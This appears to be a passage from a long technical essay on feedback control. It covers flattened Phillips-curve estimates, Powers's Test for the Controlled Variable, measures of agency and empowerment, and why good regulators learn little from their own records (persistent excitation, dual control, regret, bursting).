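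Local supply shocks could still distort the result, so they also used an instrument, a variable meant to isolate changes in demand. It combines each state's mix of industries with the growth of those industries in the rest of the country. For example, an oil boom raises demand for restaurant meals more in Texas than in Illinois. The method works if the boom doesn't also change the relative costs of Texan restaurants for reasons unrelated to demand.

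Their estimates of κ are below. Positive values mean that higher unemployment lowers inflation.

| Method | 1978–2018 | 1978–1990 | 1991–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State effects only | 0.0003 | 0.0278 | 0.0002 |
| State and time effects | 0.0062 | 0.0107 | 0.0050 |
| State and time effects, with the demand instrument | 0.0062 | 0.0109 | 0.0055 |

These numbers are small partly because κ multiplies the sum of current and expected future unemployment. In a simpler regression, one extra percentage point of unemployment lowered local inflation over the following year by 0.11 points, or by 0.34 points with the instrument, which picks out longer-lasting changes in unemployment. κ was about four times as large for rents as for other local prices.

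The curve seems to have become about a hundred times flatter after 1990 when estimated without time effects, but only about half as steep when estimated with them, and that smaller change was not statistically significant. The post-1990 estimates fit the thermostat argument, since removing national influences raises the slope from almost zero to 0.0050. But that estimate has a standard error of 0.0040, so the evidence for a hidden slope is suggestive at best. The estimate with the instrument, 0.0055 with a standard error of 0.0028, is somewhat stronger evidence.

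The earlier period needs a different explanation because the national data made the curve look too steep. Hazell and colleagues attribute this to expectations. In the early 1980s the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker raised interest rates sharply, which increased unemployment and gradually convinced people that inflation would stay lower. Long-run expectations fell by about four percentage points from 1981 to 1986, accounting for roughly two-thirds of the fall in core inflation, which excludes food and energy. In the published paper, Hazell, Herreño and colleagues (2022) conclude that the slope was already small in the early 1980s, and that inflation has been steadier since the 1990s mainly because long-run expectations have stopped moving.

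This weakens the case that good policy has masked a steep Phillips curve. If the true slope is small, a large rise in unemployment should reduce inflation only slightly. The regional estimates predict the modest movements in US inflation after 1990 fairly well. The curve itself may also have flattened a little, because US firms now change prices about 40 per cent less often than in the early 1980s.

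But steady expectations may themselves result from good policy. If people trust the bank to bring inflation back to target, they set wages and prices accordingly, and the bank has less to correct. This effect is common to all states, so the time effects remove it and the regional method can't measure it. A small regional slope therefore means that local unemployment has little effect on local prices, but monetary policy may still have a large effect on inflation.

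### After the inflation of 2021–2023

The surge in inflation after the pandemic revived the idea that the Phillips curve is steep, at least under some conditions. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) reviews the debate. Benigno and Eggertsson proposed in 2023 that the curve is flat in normal times but turns steep when job vacancies outnumber unemployed people. They later acknowledged that they had not estimated the turning point precisely. Beaudry, Hou and Portier found in 2025 that a nearly flat curve still fits US data after 2020 once the equation includes expectations. In 2026, Reis still found a bend, but a smaller one. According to the review, researchers have fitted the steepening to the data but still dispute its cause. The review judges that the relation between unemployment and wages, which Phillips studied in 1958, has held up better than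 the one for prices.

Studies of firms suggest why the Phillips curve might steepen. According to *The awakening of inflation and the return of the Phillips curve* (2026), a large rise in costs squeezes profit margins and gives firms a stronger reason to change their prices soon. Using data on Belgian manufacturers from 1999 to 2023, Lenzu (2026) reports in *Does the Phillips Curve Steepen When Costs Surge?* that large cost shocks move prices more than proportionally. But these findings describe how prices respond to costs, so they support a steeper Phillips curve only if a tight labour market also raises firms' costs substantially.

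A lapse in control could also make the curve look steeper. The Federal Reserve kept its interest rate near zero until March 2022, when inflation was already high. If this left large demand shocks uncorrected, the estimated slope would have moved back towards its true value even if the curve had no bend, as in the upper rows of the table for McLeay and Tenreyro's argument. Large supply shocks at the same time would have pushed the estimate the other way, so national data alone can't show how much each contributed. *Nonlinear Phillips Curves* (Smith, Timmermann and Wright, 2024) uses regional data to distinguish a bend in the curve from a sudden change in its slope.

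The euro area suits regional comparisons because a single central bank sets policy for many countries. In *What regional data tell us about the euro area Phillips curve*, Beschin, Paredes and colleagues (2026) studied regions in 11 of those countries from 1999 to 2023, including the inflation surge. They found that inflation still responds modestly to slack and that expectations largely shape the relation. They conclude that policies that work by reducing demand may have only limited direct effects on inflation.

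## How to detect a controller when the correlation is gone

### Three explanations for a steady temperature

Three water baths stay at 36.5 °C all day while an assistant handles cold flasks. The first has a good thermostat, and the assistant lowers flasks directly into it. The second gets no flasks, because the assistant puts them in a neighboring tank. The third gets flasks wrapped in thick foam, which lets almost no heat through. In all three, the temperature carries no information about the flasks, so the temperature records can't show which bath has the thermostat.

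Researchers usually settle a doubtful correlation with a randomised experiment. The assistant could toss a coin every ten minutes and use a cold flask only on heads. Any temperature difference between heads and tails would then have to come from the flask, but none of the baths would show one. A randomised experiment measures the flask's total effect, which includes whatever the thermostat does in response. In the regulated bath, the flask takes heat out and the heater puts the same amount back, so the total effect on temperature is zero.

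If the assistant locks the heater at its usual output so that it can no longer respond, the cooling reappears, because A is now constant in Y = D + A and the temperature follows the disturbance in full. In the other two baths the heater already runs at a constant output, and the temperature still doesn't move. The assistant can tell those two apart by using a stronger disturbance. Enough foam-wrapped flasks, left for long enough, would cool the water slightly, but flasks in the neighbouring tank never would.

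If control is perfect, a researcher cannot replace the locking with a search of the regulated bath's records for moments when the heater's output was the same. The same output always goes with the same disturbance, so there are no differences in disturbance to compare. The passenger of Rowe's perfect driver had the same difficulty. An experimenter has to create combinations of disturbance and action that never occur under regulation.

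An experiment that finds no effect can be evidence of a causal link, as *When causation does not imply correlation* points out, but only if there is an independent reason to expect an effect. Cold flasks cool water, so a bath that stays warm with cold flasks in it needs an explanation.

### The Test for the Controlled Variable

William Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, applied control theory to human behaviour and demonstrated a method that starts from such missing effects, the Test for the Controlled Variable. The psychologist Richard Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, explains it with a beaver building a dam. With two checks added, the test runs as follows:

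1. Guess which variable the system controls. The beaver might be trying to keep the noise of flowing water at zero.
2. Predict how much a disturbance would change that variable if nothing opposed it. A loudspeaker playing the sound of water should make the place louder by a known amount.
3. Apply the disturbance. If the noise rises as predicted, the beaver isn't controlling it.
4. If the noise rises less than predicted, find out what is opposing it. The beaver may be piling material around the loudspeaker.
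5. Block that action, for example with a cage around the loudspeaker, and check that the noise now rises in full.
6. Block the system's view of the variable, and check that control fails.
7. Repeat with other disturbances and other guesses until only one guess fits.

Step 5 repeats the experiment with the locked heater, and step 6 comes from Powers. Marken treats a positive result as tentative. By 2009 nobody had tested dam building systematically, although observations suggested that beavers control water noise, among other things.

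The strong correlation between disturbance and action does not remove the need to guess which variable is controlled. Some critics argued that a thermostat must control temperature because the furnace runs less when a heater is placed near the thermostat. Marken replies that a device controlling humidity could produce the same relation. Heating air lowers its relative humidity, so a device that dries a room by heating it would also cut back when someone brought in a heater. Letting in damp air at room temperature would distinguish the two, because the thermostat would not respond but the humidity controller would turn up the heat and make the room warmer.

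The guess may also need refining. If someone puts a candle next to a room thermostat, the furnace cuts back and the rest of the room gets cooler. The thermostat is controlling the temperature at its own sensor, which usually matches the temperature of the room. Kennaway, who gives this example, adds that someone who had found the furnace but not the thermostat might look for a way the furnace detects candles.

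### People at a tracking task

In Powers's basic experiment, a practised person used a control stick to keep a cursor, a short bar of light on a screen, level with a row of dots. A computer added a smooth random disturbance, so the cursor's position was the sum of the disturbance and the stick's position, or Y = D + A with a person as the controller. The person could detect the disturbance only through the cursor. A typical run lasted a minute.

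The cursor stayed within about 2 per cent of full scale. Its correlation with either the handle or the disturbance was normally below 0.1, while the correlation between disturbance and handle was normally above 0.99 in magnitude, and Powers could often reach 0.998. He reports that practised people frequently produced a correlation of zero to two significant figures, but the cursor's correlations with the handle and the disturbance can't both be that close to zero. If the handle and the disturbance vary by equal amounts and their correlation is −0.998, the cursor's two correlations must add up to 0.06.

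According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Powers's theory predicts no reliable statistical relationship between input and output. This is too general, because input and output are perfectly correlated in the heater with A = −99Y. People's low correlations fit Powers's suggestion that the handle position roughly follows the running total of past errors. In later experiments, people used a mouse to counter disturbances of differing difficulty. The correlation between cursor and mouse stayed very low however well they tracked, as it would for an integrating controller.

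Marken's *Stimulus-Response vs. Control* (2014), an online demonstration, tests whether people respond to some feature of the cursor's movement that a simple correlation misses. It repeats the same disturbance after 30 seconds. The mouse movements in the two halves typically correlate at about 0.99, while the correlation between the cursor movements is close to zero and rarely above 0.3. Memory doesn't explain the matching mouse movements, because people who close their eyes and try to repeat them fail.

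The evidence supports a weaker claim than the demonstration's conclusion that no aspect of the cursor's movement seems to cause the responses. A noiseless integrating controller given the same disturbance twice would produce the same cursor movements twice, with a correlation of 1. The low correlation therefore comes from the person's own unsteadiness. If that unsteadiness is unrelated between the two halves, a correlation of 0.3 means that the disturbance accounts for 30 per cent of the cursor's variance. The mouse takes nearly the same path both times because the person corrects the errors this unsteadiness causes as well as the disturbance.

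The strong correlation between disturbance and handle also tells us less about the person than it seems. In another of Powers's experiments, the computer made the handle's effect on the cursor up to three times as strong near the edges of the screen as in the middle. Most people didn't notice, but the graph of handle position against disturbance changed shape to follow the inverse of the programmed effect, because the handle had to be wherever its effect would cancel the disturbance. The graph's shape came from the equipment, and Powers calls the temptation to read it as a law of behaviour a "behavioral illusion". Similarly, a cyclist who squeezes the brakes harder on a wet road may look more responsive, although only the road has changed.

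### Comparing expected and observed variance

Powers turned the test into a calculation using a screen with four cursors. Each cursor had its own random disturbance, and the handle moved two of them one way and two the other. The person silently chose one to hold steady. For each cursor, Powers calculated the variance it would have if the handle and the disturbance were unrelated, and compared this with its actual variance. He expressed the result as a stability factor, which is zero if the two variances match and negative if the cursor is steadier than expected. The chosen cursor typically scored between −4 and −9. The others scored between −1 and 1 in short runs and close to zero in ten-minute runs. When Powers covered the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard, the person lost control of it, but covering the others made no difference.

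In Kennaway's first simulation, the disturbance and the action each have a variance of about 1. If they were independent, the outcome, which is their sum, would have a variance of about 2. The rejection ratio of 23.2 implies that the outcome's variance is 1/23.2², or about 0.0019. The variance expected under independence is therefore about 1,080 times the observed one, although the correlation between disturbance and outcome is hard to tell from chance.

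The ratio also works when the observer can measure only part of the disturbance. In Kennaway's third simulation, the variances are 0.91 for the measured part, 1.00 for the action and 0.0021 for the outcome, which gives a ratio of about 900.

But the ratio doesn't rank controllers by how steady they keep the outcome. For the heater with a noisy sensor, it can be compared with a simpler ratio, the variance with the heater locked divided by the variance with the heater working:

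| Gain k | Outcome's variance | Expected variance if D and A were independent | Expected ÷ observed | Locked ÷ working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.45 | 5.8 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 9 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 9 | 4 |

Gains of 0.6 and 1 keep the bath equally steady, but the ratio of expected to observed variance is higher at a gain of 1 because the heater acts more vigorously. The simpler ratio ranks the gains correctly, but it requires locking the heater or knowing how the disturbance alone would affect the bath.

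*Beyond Correlation*, a preprint that also uses simulated feedback systems, proposes a related definition of causation. A variable is a cause if its influence reduces uncertainty about another variable that is exposed to unpredictable inputs. Comparing a locked controller with a working one in Kennaway's first simulation would give a reduction of about 4.5 bits, the logarithm of the rejection ratio. A record of perfect control would not be enough to calculate this reduction, because the outcome is constant and there is no uncertainty left for the action to reduce.

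### Steadiness without a controller

A nail holds a board still against a push, but Kennaway doesn't count it as a control system. The wood pushes back with exactly equal force, so an observer who treated that force as an action would find a perfect correlation between disturbance and action, and almost no movement.

The ball in the steep bowl scores even higher on the variance test. If the slope removes 99 per cent of every displacement, the action is −0.99D and the outcome is 0.01D. The expected variance is 1.98 and the observed variance is 0.0001, so the ratio is 19,800, about eighteen times that of Kennaway's controller.

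Kennaway distinguishes a control system from a passive one by its use of an energy source to hold its variable in place. A thermostat stops working when its power is cut, while a nail keeps holding. The energy source isn't always obvious. A float valve in a water tank, for example, is powered by the pressure of the incoming water, so cutting its power means closing the supply pipe. Step 6 of the test is another check, because a nail has no sensor to cover. A lasting error isn't a reliable sign of a passive system, because a controller can have one too. Under a steady disturbance, the ball stays slightly off centre, and the temperature controlled by the heater with A = −99Y stays slightly off its set point.

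An observer can mistake a large store of heat for a controlled system because its temperature changes slowly. Suppose a huge tank takes 100 hours to go 63 per cent of the way to a new temperature after the weather changes. After one hour it has gone only 1 per cent of the way, and someone who expected it to respond like a small bath would suspect a thermostat. Predicting the response from the tank's actual size prevents the mistake. If the size is unknown, a lasting disturbance will still distinguish the tank from a system with an integrating thermostat. The tank's temperature moves further from its old value over time, whereas under the thermostat the error is largest at the start and then disappears.

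### Controllers that the test misses

A disturbance that changes too fast reaches the outcome before the controller can respond. In the integrating loop with a gain of k, the fraction of an oscillating disturbance that reaches the outcome is ω/√(ω² + k²), where ω is 2π times the number of oscillations per second. With Kennaway's gain of 100, the fraction is 1 per cent for a disturbance that oscillates once every six seconds, 71 per cent at 16 oscillations per second, and over 99 per cent at 160. An experimenter who used only the fastest disturbance would conclude that nothing was controlling the outcome.

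A disturbance can also be too large for the controller to cancel. If a heater can change the water temperature by at most 5 °C, it can offset all of a 4 °C disturbance but can only reduce an 8 °C disturbance to 3 °C.

Forcing the outcome itself to a new value is harder to interpret. Kennaway explains that a weak attempt only adds another disturbance, which the controller cancels, while a strong one pushes the system into a state it never normally reaches. If an experimenter held the outcome in his first simulation one unit above target, the action would fall by 100 units every second until something broke or reached its limit. The experiment would show that the controller responds to the outcome, but not how it behaves in ordinary use.

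Often the experimenter is measuring the wrong variable. Powers showed people four cursors and asked them to hold constant some aspect of the display other than the position of one cursor. Many were baffled at first, but most eventually found one. They could keep two cursors level with each other, three in a straight line, or three at a fixed angle. Powers counts 16 possibilities, including the four single-cursor positions, and the handle can control only one at a time.

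Suppose a person keeps cursors 1 and 4 level. The handle moves them in opposite directions, so it has to supply half the difference between their disturbances. Both cursors then wander together, following the average of the two disturbances. If each disturbance has a variance of 1, the variance test gives:

| Guess about what the person controls | Expected variance | Observed variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
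| Position of cursor 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Position of cursor 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Gap between cursors 1 and 4 | 4 | close to 0 | very large |

The person is controlling something related to cursor 1 very well, even though the ratio for cursor 1 itself is only 3. A modest ratio can therefore be a reason to test similar variables. In research on how people catch a ball, for example, Marken listed the ball's path, velocity and acceleration in the catcher's view as candidates for the controlled variable, and reported in 2009 that nobody had yet run the tests needed to choose between them.

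A moving target causes a similar problem. In Kennaway's simulation where the target varies as much as the disturbance, the outcome has a variance of 1 and the action a variance of 2. The expected variance is therefore 3, and the ratio for the outcome is also 3. The ratio for the error would again be about 1,080, but an observer must know or guess the target to calculate the error. When Powers had people move the cursor in a steady rhythm, the handle moved in the same rhythm until the disturbance began. The handle's movements then became irregular, while the cursor kept its rhythm.

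*Doing Research on Purpose* (Marken, 2014) gives an everyday example. One person moves a finger at random while a friend keeps a fingertip in line with it. An observer can see the friend's movements as caused by the other finger or as aimed at staying close to it. A rigid rod between the two fingers would produce the same correlation. Gently pushing the friend's hand could help settle the matter. If the friend is controlling the gap, the fingertip will return to the other finger, which the push won't have moved. With a rod, the push would move both fingers.

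### What each measure shows under perfect regulation

An experimenter measures Ay and Polani's interventional information flow by setting one variable and recording how the distribution of another changes. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's empowerment is the most information that a system's actions could pass to an outcome, over all the ways of choosing those actions. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity.

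The table below compares the measures using Ashby's letter game. It includes the winning player with the target fixed at *a*, and the same player when someone else draws the target at random. In the "Blank game", a misprint has put *a* in every cell, but the player still makes the usual replies. The last player always chooses α in the ordinary game.

| Measure, in bits | Winner, fixed target | Winner, random target | Blank game | Always α |
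|---|---|---|---|---|
| I(D;Y), row and outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.585 |
| I(D;A), row and column | 1.585 | 0 | 1.585 | 0 |
| I(G;Y), target and outcome | 0 | 1.585 | 0 | 0 |
| Information flow from row to outcome, player free to reply | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.585 |
| Effect of the row with the column fixed | 1.585 | 1.585 | 0 | 1.585 |
| Empowerment of the player, row known | 1.585 | 1.585 | 0 | 1.585 |

The winner with a fixed target and the player of the blank game leave identical records. Imposing the rows at random doesn't distinguish them, because the outcome is *a* every time in both games. Only fixing the column or trying different columns reveals that the first player is holding the outcome at *a*, while the second player's replies make no difference.

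Empowerment measures how much the available columns could affect the outcome. The winner and the player who always chooses α have the same columns, so they have the same empowerment. Similarly, a thermostat with a jammed switch still has a working heater, so the heater's capacity to warm the water is not evidence that the thermostat is regulating the temperature. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) uses empowerment as a measure of agency but adds test cases to catch false positives. A system with only one possible action may look active but has zero empowerment. An outside schedule, such as the timer that turns up a heater at nine each morning, can look like choice if the analyst treats it as an action.

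The last row of the table also depends on knowing the disturbance. If an experimenter imposed columns at random and ignored the rows, every letter would be equally likely under every column, so the measured influence would be zero. LuValle and colleagues warn of the same problem for any outcome that is the xor of two random bits.

Using the information doesn't guarantee success either. LuValle and colleagues' two controllers with identical information profiles had to match a random bit, but one reversed its action. In simulations with some error at every stage, the non-reversing controller succeeded 78.8 per cent of the time and the reversing one 21.2 per cent. A player who ignored the bit would succeed half the time. The test for a controlled variable detects this difference because it starts from a guess about the outcome, and the reversing controller drives that outcome away from its target.

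### From control to agency

A thermostat passes every step of the test. People who hesitate to call it an agent usually want some further ability, and Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose one that researchers can test in *Discovering Agents*. They suggest that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy (the rule connecting what it senses to what it does) if its actions affected the world differently.

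Kenton and colleagues illustrate the idea with a mouse on three squares in a row. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the chosen side only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. Choosing right gives the mouse a 70 per cent chance of finding the cheese, and choosing left gives it 30 per cent. If the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, or makes the ice usually send the mouse the opposite way, the figures swap. A mouse that has had time to learn about the change will choose left. Kenton and colleagues don't count a rock that happens to block a pipe as an agent, because it would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

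The same experiments can show what the mouse wants. The mouse cares about its position only as a way to get cheese, so if the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, it has no reason to adjust to changes in the ice. Kenton and colleagues turn such comparisons into an algorithm that identifies decisions and goals. Their proof that the algorithm gives the right answer assumes, among other things, that agents always choose optimally and that experimenters can change every relevant mechanism in ways the agents can respond to.

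A thermostat fails this test because its rule stays the same when the effects of its actions change. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled when it should heat, the controller that changes its action by half the latest error would turn an initial error of 8 °C into 12, 18 and then 27 °C. The thermostat's designers, however, would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Similarly, when an AI system learns by trial and error, they count the training process as an agent, but generally not the trained system if its policy no longer changes.

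It can be hard to tell whether a controller is following a fixed rule or changing it. The integrating thermostat, for example, made up for its weakened heater without changing its rule. In a subtler case, one of Powers's experiments reversed the handle's effect on the cursor near the middle of the screen. People skipped quickly across that region, but so did a computer simulation with a fixed rule, so the skipping doesn't show that people had adapted to the changed consequences. Reversing the handle's effect everywhere would be a better test, since a fixed rule would then drive the cursor off the screen, while a person could learn to push the other way.

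*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a related criticism of the algorithm, which can find an agent in a model that gives the mechanisms their own variables but none in essentially the same model without them. The paper proposes a measure of degree instead of a yes-or-no answer. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which builds on Kenton and colleagues' definition, also treats agency as a matter of degree. It grades how a system generates actions, how well it models their outcomes and how it adapts. The scale for actions runs from reactive to stateful to epistemic. A simple thermostat would probably count as reactive and an integrating one as stateful.

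*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that no such test can be free of an observer's choices. Any system with inputs and outputs can be described as pursuing a goal, even a rock rolling down a hill, so deciding which goals are meaningful requires a standard from outside the system. The controlled-variable test narrows the choice somewhat by ruling out the rock. If someone puts a log in its way, the rock stops, and nothing opposes the log. But the thermostat supports the paper's argument, because Kenton and colleagues' verdict on it depends on whether the observer includes the designers in the analysis.

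Other recent work objects to judging agency by behaviour at all. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out that a person whose body can't carry out an intended action still has the brain's capacity for agency. It also notes that modern thermostats combine the present error with its running total and rate of change, and that some capacity-based accounts would count sufficiently complex thermostats as agents. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) argues that Kenton and colleagues, among others, model agents from the outside, so their approaches may predict behaviour without revealing the mechanism behind it.

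The objection also applies to the Test for the Controlled Variable, which can show that a person controls the gap between two cursors but not how. In the experiments with an uneven handle, Powers found that simulated controllers behaved the same way whether their internal response was linear or nonlinear. A more elaborate model with three levels was indistinguishable from a real person except in its first move.

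## What a good regulator can no longer learn from its own results

An outside observer can lock a heater or cover a sensor to find out how a regulated bath works, but the regulator itself usually has only its own readings and actions to learn from. According to Weinberg and Weinberg's paradox, the better the regulator works, the less it can learn from them about how to improve. A post on Gerald Weinberg's blog, *The Fundamental Regulator Paradox* (2010), quotes a writer on software projects who applies this to planning, arguing that overly precise estimates and strict processes cut off the information a project needs to adapt.

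The paradox applies both to learning which disturbance is present now and to learning how the system responds to the regulator's actions. A regulator can use memory to identify the current disturbance, as an integrating thermostat does. But even an endless record of steady operation may not show how the system responds.

### Two baths with identical records

Suppose that the water's deviation from its target follows

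Y_(t+1) = aY_t + bA_t + ε_(t+1).

Here a is the share of a deviation that would remain after one step without the heater, b is the effect of one unit of action, and ε is fresh noise with a variance of 1. The controller always sets A_t = −Y_t, so

Y_(t+1) = (a − b)Y_t + ε_(t+1).

A stable bath with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 and a runaway bath with a = 1.4 and b = 1.0 both have a − b = 0.4, so they produce records with exactly the same statistics, however long the controller runs. Yet if the controller failed, the stable bath would drift back to its target, while deviations in the runaway bath would grow by 40 per cent at each step.

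The controller can still work out every disturbance. Subtracting 0.4Y_t from Y_(t+1) gives ε_(t+1) exactly, whichever bath it is in.

The difficulty arises because the controller lacks variation in its action that doesn't simply follow the outcome. Rowe's passenger lacked the same thing with a perfect driver. Too little variation in the outcome isn't the cause, because after n steps the estimate of 0.4 has a standard error of about √(0.84/n), whatever the size of the noise. A bath with a hundredth of the noise would give an equally good estimate if its thermometer were fine enough.

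The record shows that the controller could do better. Successive outcomes have a correlation of 0.4, so part of each deviation is predictable. A better action would remove that part and lower the outcome's variance from 1.19 to 1. But the best gain, a/b, is 1.8 for the stable bath and 1.4 for the runaway one. Using 1.8 in the runaway bath would change the carry-over from 0.4 to −0.4 and leave the variance at 1.19.

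*Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) warns that parameters identified in an open-loop test may not be identifiable once a controller is running. Whether they are then depends on what the engineer already knows and which inputs they can vary. In the bath, knowing either a or b would be enough to find the other.

### Ways to tell the baths apart

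Any of the following changes would separate them:

| Change | Measurement | Stable bath | Runaway bath |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Share of a deviation left after one step | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Add 1 to the action once | Effect on the next outcome | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Raise the gain from 1 to 1.4 | Share of a deviation left after one step | 0.2 | 0 |
| Raise the target by 1, with A = G − Y | Rise in the average outcome | 0.83 | 1.67 |

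The most general method is to add small random amounts to the action. With additions of standard deviation s, the estimate of b has a standard error of 1/(s√n) after n steps. To separate 0.5 from 1.0 by two standard errors, the controller could use s = 0.1 for 1,600 steps or s = 0.4 for 100 steps. Either choice adds about 5 to the total squared error in the stable bath and about 19 in the runaway one. The slower test is barely noticeable, because the squared error over 1,600 steps would have added up to about 1,900 anyway.

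Changing the gain can even improve control. Raising it to 1.4 lowers the outcome's variance from 1.19 to 1.04 in the stable bath and to 1 in the runaway one. Lowering it to 0.5 would also distinguish the two baths, but would raise the variance to 1.73 in the stable bath and 5.26 in the runaway one. If the gain had already been the best one, any change would have made control worse.

Changing the target temperature only to learn from the result takes the water away from the right temperature, but there is no such drawback when someone wanted the change anyway.

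A controller with more memory may not need a test. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019) repeats the standard result that identification is not feasible with constant feedback and no external signal, but that feedback of high enough order helps. For example, the controller could respond to the average of its last two readings. The older reading would then affect the next outcome with a coefficient of −0.25 in the stable bath and −0.5 in the runaway one. This would raise the variance to 1.46 in the stable bath and 2.08 in the runaway one. The method works only if the water itself doesn't respond to older temperatures.

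Random additions also help when disturbances persist from one step to the next. In that case, the controller's ordinary actions are related to later disturbances, which biases a direct estimate of b. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) finds that direct methods are often inconsistent in practice for linear systems, meaning that more data doesn't bring their estimates to the true value. A method that uses an added signal requires only that the signal be independent of the noise. Similarly, following the advice to run projects more loosely produces more variation, but managers who still act only in response to problems may not learn what their actions achieve.

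### Persistent excitation and dual control

Engineers call data rich enough to identify a system persistently exciting. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) gives the formal condition. Put the signals whose effects the controller must separate, here Y_t and A_t, into a vector φ_t. There must be a window length T and a number α > 0 such that, for every starting time,

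Σ φ_t φ_tᵀ ≥ αI,

where the sum runs over the window and I is the identity matrix. This means that every weighted combination of Y and A must keep varying. With A_t = −Y_t, the combination Y_t + A_t is always zero, so the condition fails. With random additions, Y_t + A_t equals the addition, and the condition can hold.

Around 1960, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum coined the term "dual control" for the problem of choosing actions that both steer a system and reveal how it works. An action that is slightly worse now may be worth taking because what it reveals improves later control.

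For example, suppose that heating also has a cost, so the controller should minimise the average of Y² + A². Its model says a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, but the true values are 1.21 and 1.0:

| | a | b | Best gain | Average cost at a gain of 0.62 | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's model | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| True system | 1.21 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 2.12 | 1.98 |

The controller uses a gain of 0.62, which is best for its model. The model predicts that 0.59 of each deviation will remain after one step, and it does. The average cost also matches the prediction exactly. Nothing in the record would ever correct the model, although a different gain would lower the average cost. Adaptive controllers, which update their models as they run, can get stuck in this way. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* cites a proof by Becker and colleagues that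 such controllers' estimates can settle on false values.

Random additions large enough to separate the two values of b by two standard errors would add about 50 to the total loss. The better gain would then reduce the loss by about 0.15 per step, making up for the test after about 340 steps. If the model had been right, the test would have added about 24 to the loss with no benefit. Whether a dual controller should run the test therefore depends on how likely each case is and how many steps remain. An exact solution must also account for how each action would change the controller's later uncertainty, which is practical only for small problems.

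### The least that learning can cost

Researchers measure the cost of learning by regret, the total extra cost compared with a controller that knew the system from the start. A rough calculation shows how regret grows with the number of steps, T. Random additions with variance s² cost about Ts² over the whole run. The squared error in the estimated gain is about 1/(Ts²), and acting on it for T steps costs about 1/s². Leaving out constants, the total is

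Ts² + 1/s²,

which is smallest when s² = 1/√T. The regret is then about 2√T. If ordinary operation already reveals the best gain, no additions are needed. The squared error after t steps is then about 1/t, and adding this up over the run gives roughly log T.

*Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) proves when each rate applies to linear systems with quadratic costs, if every action has a cost. The worst-case regret grows as √T if some change in the system that good control would hide also changes the best gain. If no hidden change affects the best gain, the regret grows as log T, and it stays bounded if small changes in the system leave the best gain unaffected to first order. These rates apply near a model known in advance, within a distance that shrinks as the run gets longer. For the bath with costly heating, the worst-case regret grows as √T if a and b are both unknown.

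The result changes when actions carry no penalty. The best gain is then a/b, and under it the outcome is pure noise. A bath with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 looks the same as one with a = 1.8 and b = 1.0, but both need a gain of 1.8, so confusing them does no harm. Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, show that a short initial test is enough here. After that, the controller can always use the gain that is best for its current estimates, and its expected regret grows no faster than log² T. Between 10,000 and a million steps, log² T slightly more than doubles, whereas √T grows tenfold. The Weinbergs' paradox matters very little in these cases because the controller doesn't need the information that good control hides.

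Free actions alone don't guarantee this. Vignola and colleagues construct systems in which the best action is close to zero, so a controller that acts well learns little about what its actions do. They prove the worst-case regret for this family grows at least as fast as √T over T steps. The constants are small, though, and the bound exceeds zero only after about 44 million steps.

In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, a push moves the cart and tips the pole in a ratio that depends only on the pole's length. When a learner was given this ratio but not the strength of the push, its regret over 700,000 steps fitted the slow growth rate. Without the ratio, regret grew visibly faster.

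### Quiet periods and sudden bursts

Uninformative data can also make an adaptive controller unstable. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* explains this with an example from Brian Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985). The controller chooses

A_t = −θ₁Y_t + θ₂G

and keeps adjusting θ₁ and θ₂. If the target is 1 and the system is the stable bath, many settings hold the outcome exactly on target:

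| θ₁ | θ₂ | Resting outcome | Resting action | Share of a deviation left after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3.6 | 3.8 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| 3.9 | 4.1 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.05 |

At rest, the outcome and the action are the same in every row. Small disturbances can therefore push the settings from one row towards the next, and nothing in the steady record corrects them. Once θ₁ passes 3.8, each deviation is larger than the last and has the opposite sign. At θ₁ = 3.9, a deviation of 0.01 would reach 1 in about 95 steps if the settings stayed fixed. These large swings give the controller informative data, so it corrects its settings and the outcome becomes quiet again. The drift can then start over. Anderson's remedy was to add input signals that contain many frequencies.

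Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proves that for a wide class of estimation methods, arbitrarily small disturbances can lead to large errors. The worst error depends on the size of the signals and the range of parameter values that the method allows, and it doesn't vanish as the disturbances shrink. The proof uses signals chosen to maximize the error, so it shows that such errors are possible but not that they are common.

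The system can also change during a quiet period while the estimates stay the same. If nobody disturbs a bath for a month, its heater could lose half its power without affecting the temperature, and the first cold flask would then cool the water more than expected. Tsakalis describes the estimator as "blind" to such changes. A common protection against bursts is to stop adjusting the settings while errors are small. This helps when the system is constant, but is not guaranteed to help when the system slowly changes.

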